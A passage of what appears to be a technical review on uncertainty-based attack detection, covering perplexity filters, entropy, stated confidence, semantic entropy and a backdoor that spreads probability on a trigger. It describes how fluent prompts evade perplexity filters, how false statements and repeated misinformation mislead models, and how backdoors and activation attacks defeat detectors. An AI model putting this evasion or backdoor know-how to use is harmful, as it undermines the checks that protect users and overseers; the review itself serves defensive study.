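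The figures for Prior Networks look doubtful on this test. Their joint success rate of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 means the detector rejects 25% of clean pictures and misses 25% of attacks. Adding the clean error rate of about 8%, the system fails on at most 58% of pictures. Malinin and Gales give the attack budget as 30, presumably out of 255. If their attack had been the best possible, the reduction would yield a classifier with at least 42% robust accuracy at 15/255. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on much stronger attacks than FGSM, kept 45.8% accuracy at about half that budget. More likely, a better attack would get past the Prior Network more often. Malinin and Gales's attack also aimed at only one wrong class per picture, so even a perfect version would have missed some errors.

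A more recent claim, made by Vashagh and Razavi-Far in 2026, passes this test easily. Their second network accepted 57.2% of misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. If the attack fools the first network on nearly every picture, the system withstands it on at most about 43% of them. The implied classifier would then have a robust accuracy of at most about 43% at 4/255, well below what researchers had already achieved in 2021.

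The standard for judging detectors rises as classifiers improve. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Ledda and colleagues tested, the most robust from 2021 kept 66.6% accuracy at 8/255, and the most robust from 2023 kept 71.1%. By the reduction, these figures are the comparison for claims about detectors at 16/255. A detector that did much better at 16/255, with few false alarms, would imply a larger advance in robust classification than the field made in those two years.

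## Uncertainty signals in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A detector can use these probabilities to measure how unexpected a prompt is, or how uncertain the model is about its answer. A user can also ask the model how confident it is.

### Perplexity, answer entropy and stated confidence

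Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gave to token *t* after reading the tokens before it. Four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2, and four with a probability of 0.01 have a perplexity of 100. A perplexity of 100 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

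Answer entropy is predictive entropy computed over the model's possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, the options take the place of the classes. Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different texts with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model) in 2024, therefore groups answers by meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation, the detector samples *K* answers to the same question, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and computes

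$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{m}\frac{|C_m|}{K}\ln\frac{|C_m|}{K}$$

where |*C*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times. If five answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and two Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. If all ten mean Sydney, it is zero.

Stated confidence is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. It works even with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

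| Signal | What it can reveal | What triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompt | Text unlike what the model expects | A high value |
| Answer entropy | Indecision between answers | A high value |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model puts into words | A low value |

### Strange text and fluent text

Some automated attacks on language models produce strings of unrelated words and symbols. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity. This filter suits such attacks because perplexity rises immediately when text is not fluent, is ungrammatical or doesn't follow from what came before.

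A long prompt can hide a short strange passage. If 96 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and four have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 2.3, although it is 100 for the four strange tokens alone. A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately to catch such passages. An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can often evade it, although a windowed one is harder to evade.

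A perplexity filter has little to detect when an attack reads like ordinary writing. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes an attack on the Qwen2.5 models that raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 cases and maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity also varied so much between cases that any threshold would have caused many false alarms or missed many attacks.

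Fluent attacks may also be more effective. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared several ways of rewording a question to make a model hallucinate. On open-source models, the methods that used a language model to write natural rewordings succeeded more often, and their questions had much lower perplexity. A perplexity filter would therefore have been more likely to flag the less successful attacks.

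Changes in entropy can sometimes reveal fluent adversarial text that perplexity misses. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions throughout the prompt and accumulates the changes, so that a small but persistent shift eventually triggers an alarm. In one of the paper's examples, this method detected an adversarial passage whose windowed perplexity stayed below the detection threshold throughout. Entropy can rise where perplexity doesn't because it depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear.

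### False statements in the prompt

An attacker can also make a model answer wrongly by adding false information to the prompt. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) put a false statement before a question. For example, they put "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" before a question about who directed the film. They took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and kept, for each model, the ones it had answered correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy on those questions.

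| Model | Unaltered prompt | Unrelated statement | False statement once | False statement ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 86.6% | 51.6% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9% | 73.4% | 35.9% | 15.8% |

Fastowski and Kasneci found that a single false statement in a prompt generally raised uncertainty, measured by token entropy, perplexity and token probability. Repeating the statement made all four models they tested more certain of their wrong answers, and in one case uncertainty fell by 52.8% relative to unaltered prompts. They concluded that uncertainty is unsuitable for detecting attacks. Image classifiers show a similar reversal under stronger attacks.

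The 52.8% probably overstates the reversal in a detector's task, because it seems to compare wrong answers under attack with wrong answers on unaltered prompts. GPT-4o gave only about ten wrong answers per run on unaltered prompts, presumably to questions on which its uncertainty was already high. A detector has to separate wrong answers under attack from all answers on unaltered prompts, most of which are correct and confident.

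*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of adding an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated statement, using seven models and three sets of questions. It again used only questions that the model could answer correctly. The table shows results for three of the smaller models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each cell under an attack gives the accuracy, then the average token entropy of the answers.

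| Model | Entropy without attack | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 46.9%, 0.78 | 42.4%, 0.30 | 74.4%, 0.36 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.19 | 13.1%, 0.51 | 29.8%, 0.23 | 55.0%, 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 43.9%, 0.64 | 29.1%, 0.23 | 65.6%, 0.37 |

The instruction raised entropy sharply in all three models. The false statement lowered it slightly in two of them, although it caused more errors in those two than the instruction did. This resembles the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks on images. An instruction to give any wrong answer spreads probability over the many possible ones, while a false statement supplies one particular wrong answer.

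Entropy was also higher after the unrelated statement than after the false one in all three models, even though the unrelated statement did much less harm. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore have prioritized the less harmful prompts.

Fastowski and colleagues trained detectors on entropy, perplexity and token probability. These reached average AUROCs of 0.948 for the instruction attack, 0.867 for the false-statement attack and 0.89 for the unrelated-statement attack. The detectors were random forests, which could also learn to flag low entropy, so these figures don't show that attacks raise uncertainty. Each detector was also trained on the attack it had to detect, and a single detector for all three attacks did worse. Fastowski and colleagues left for future work the case of attackers who deliberately avoid raising uncertainty.

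### Confidence in words

A more basic weakness of stated confidence is that it hardly changes under many attacks. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) first tried attacks that did not target confidence, on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive. These attacks reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. A detector that relies on the model expressing doubt would have missed many of the errors.

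They then designed attacks to lower the stated confidence. One repeatedly replaces, swaps or removes words in the question while keeping its meaning similar, and asks the model for its confidence after each attempt. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MedMCQA, which contains medical exam questions. The model either gave an answer and a confidence directly or first rated its confidence in each step of its reasoning.

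| Questions | How the model gave its confidence | Average confidence before | After | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Directly | 94.1% | 93.4% | 21.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Step by step | 68.8% | 58.7% | 28.1% |
| MedMCQA | Directly | 93.7% | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| MedMCQA | Step by step | 63.6% | 52.9% | 43.2% |

When the model answered directly, an attack targeting only confidence changed more than a fifth of its correct answers but barely affected its confidence. Larger models gave similar results. Averaged over all datasets and ways of asking, the same attack lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13.3% of its correct answers. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 4.7 points and 26.6%.

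Some of these changes may be reasonable, since removing a word can change a question's meaning. But Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from questions one by one, and average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A confidence score that stays high when nobody could answer the question is a poor indicator of whether the model knows the answer.

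Under-confidence attacks can lower a model's confidence substantially. Adding an optimised string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every question, lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by as much as 29.5 points in one setting. The average drop was 10.3 points for that model and only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter missed most prompts containing a more natural version of such strings. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They expected such attacks to have less room to raise it because the models were already so confident. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass as a confident one may therefore not need to attack the confidence at all.

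### Uncertainty changed by fine-tuning

Someone who can train a model has more direct control over its uncertainty. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. They trained the model to keep its usual answer but spread its probability almost evenly over the options whenever the trigger was present. Their loss was

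$$\mathcal L = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u \,\|\, p(x_{\text{trigger}})\big) + \mathcal L_c$$

where *u* is the even split, *p* is the model's distribution over the options, and *L*_c is the ordinary training loss that preserves the answers.

The questions had six options. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.28 nats. If it gives that option 0.17 and the others 0.166 each, its answer is the same, but its entropy is 1.79 nats, almost the maximum.

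Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on a summarisation task not used in training. With a short text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. They report that the answers stayed the same and that accuracy without the trigger was unaffected. On medical questions, the success rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the other three models. Further training on 2,000 clean questions did not weaken the backdoor in Mistral-7B.

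The success rate is a poor measure of the size of the effect, because any rise in entropy counted as a success if a second measure of uncertainty also rose. But the loss pushes the entropy towards its maximum, and the examples Zeng and colleagues show are consistent with a large change.

Other backdoors lower entropy instead. *DualSentinel* (2026) examines attacks that make a model produce a fixed piece of text. Once the attack takes effect, each token follows almost automatically from the last, and entropy mostly falls below 0.01. The paper's detector therefore treats unusually low entropy as a sign of attack. It suits attacks with a fixed output, but the backdoor that Zeng and colleagues planted would raise entropy, which this detector does not flag. Their result also suggests that an attacker could train a backdoored model to keep its entropy in a normal range.

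### Hallucinations that a model repeats

Detectors based on semantic entropy are designed to detect errors rather than attacks. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, treats higher semantic entropy as higher risk, and HalluScan treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is factual. However, a model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten sampled answers has a semantic entropy of zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations, in which the model's answers vary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from the same sampled answers, and still finds that consistently confident hallucinations are hard to identify. An attacker who induces a consistent error would therefore exploit a weakness that exists even without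 an attack.

In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose a signal that may catch some of these errors. They switch off some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and measure the mutual information among the resulting versions, much as a dropout detector does. On questions with a supporting text, acting on this signal roughly halved the errors that a confidence filter let through. It helps less when the model answers from memory. The errors in these tests were ordinary mistakes, so an attacker might still make the versions agree, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout passes on images.

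A detector can also read a model's internal activations. Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026), in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts hallucination from the activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.90. They then attacked the probe by amplifying the few activations that carried most of the signal, and report that less than 10% of the attack was visible to the defender. But the attacker had to change activations while the model was running, which someone who can only send prompts can't do. The probe also doesn't compute entropy, so the result is not direct evidence about semantic entropy.

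### What changes from pictures to text

Several arguments about images rely on changing a picture gradually, including the proof that some blend of a clean and an attacked picture is misclassified with the clean picture's entropy. Words can't be blended this way, since no word is partway between "Portugal" and "Spain". Replacing one word can make entropy jump, so there may be no attacked text with exactly the clean text's entropy, though the attacker only needs a value that the detector accepts.

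The attacker also can't produce a readable sentence by taking small gradient steps through text. *SECA* (2025), which rewords questions to cause hallucinations, searches without gradients for versions that stay coherent and keep the original meaning. These two requirements replace the perturbation budget, but they are much harder to check than a limit on pixel values, because adding one "not" can reverse the correct answer and a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged.

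Similarity of meaning also isn't a proper distance. A checker may accept that question A means the same as B, and B the same as C, but reject A and C as a pair. Tramèr's conversion of a detector into a classifier depends on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply directly when such a checker defines the allowed changes. False statements in the prompt don't fit the idea of a small change, because they leave the question as it was and add information that the model would be right to use if it came from a more trustworthy source.

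Sampling makes both detection and attack computationally demanding. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy always requires several answers. With ten answers, the defender must run ten generations per question, plus up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. Ten answers are still a small sample. If a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will be that answer about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero.

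An attacker who tested 1,000 rewordings against this detector would need 10,000 answers. But the attacker may not have to measure entropy during the search. If a change to the prompt makes the model give the same wrong answer in nine of ten samples, the semantic entropy is only 0.325 nats, whatever the tenth answer is.
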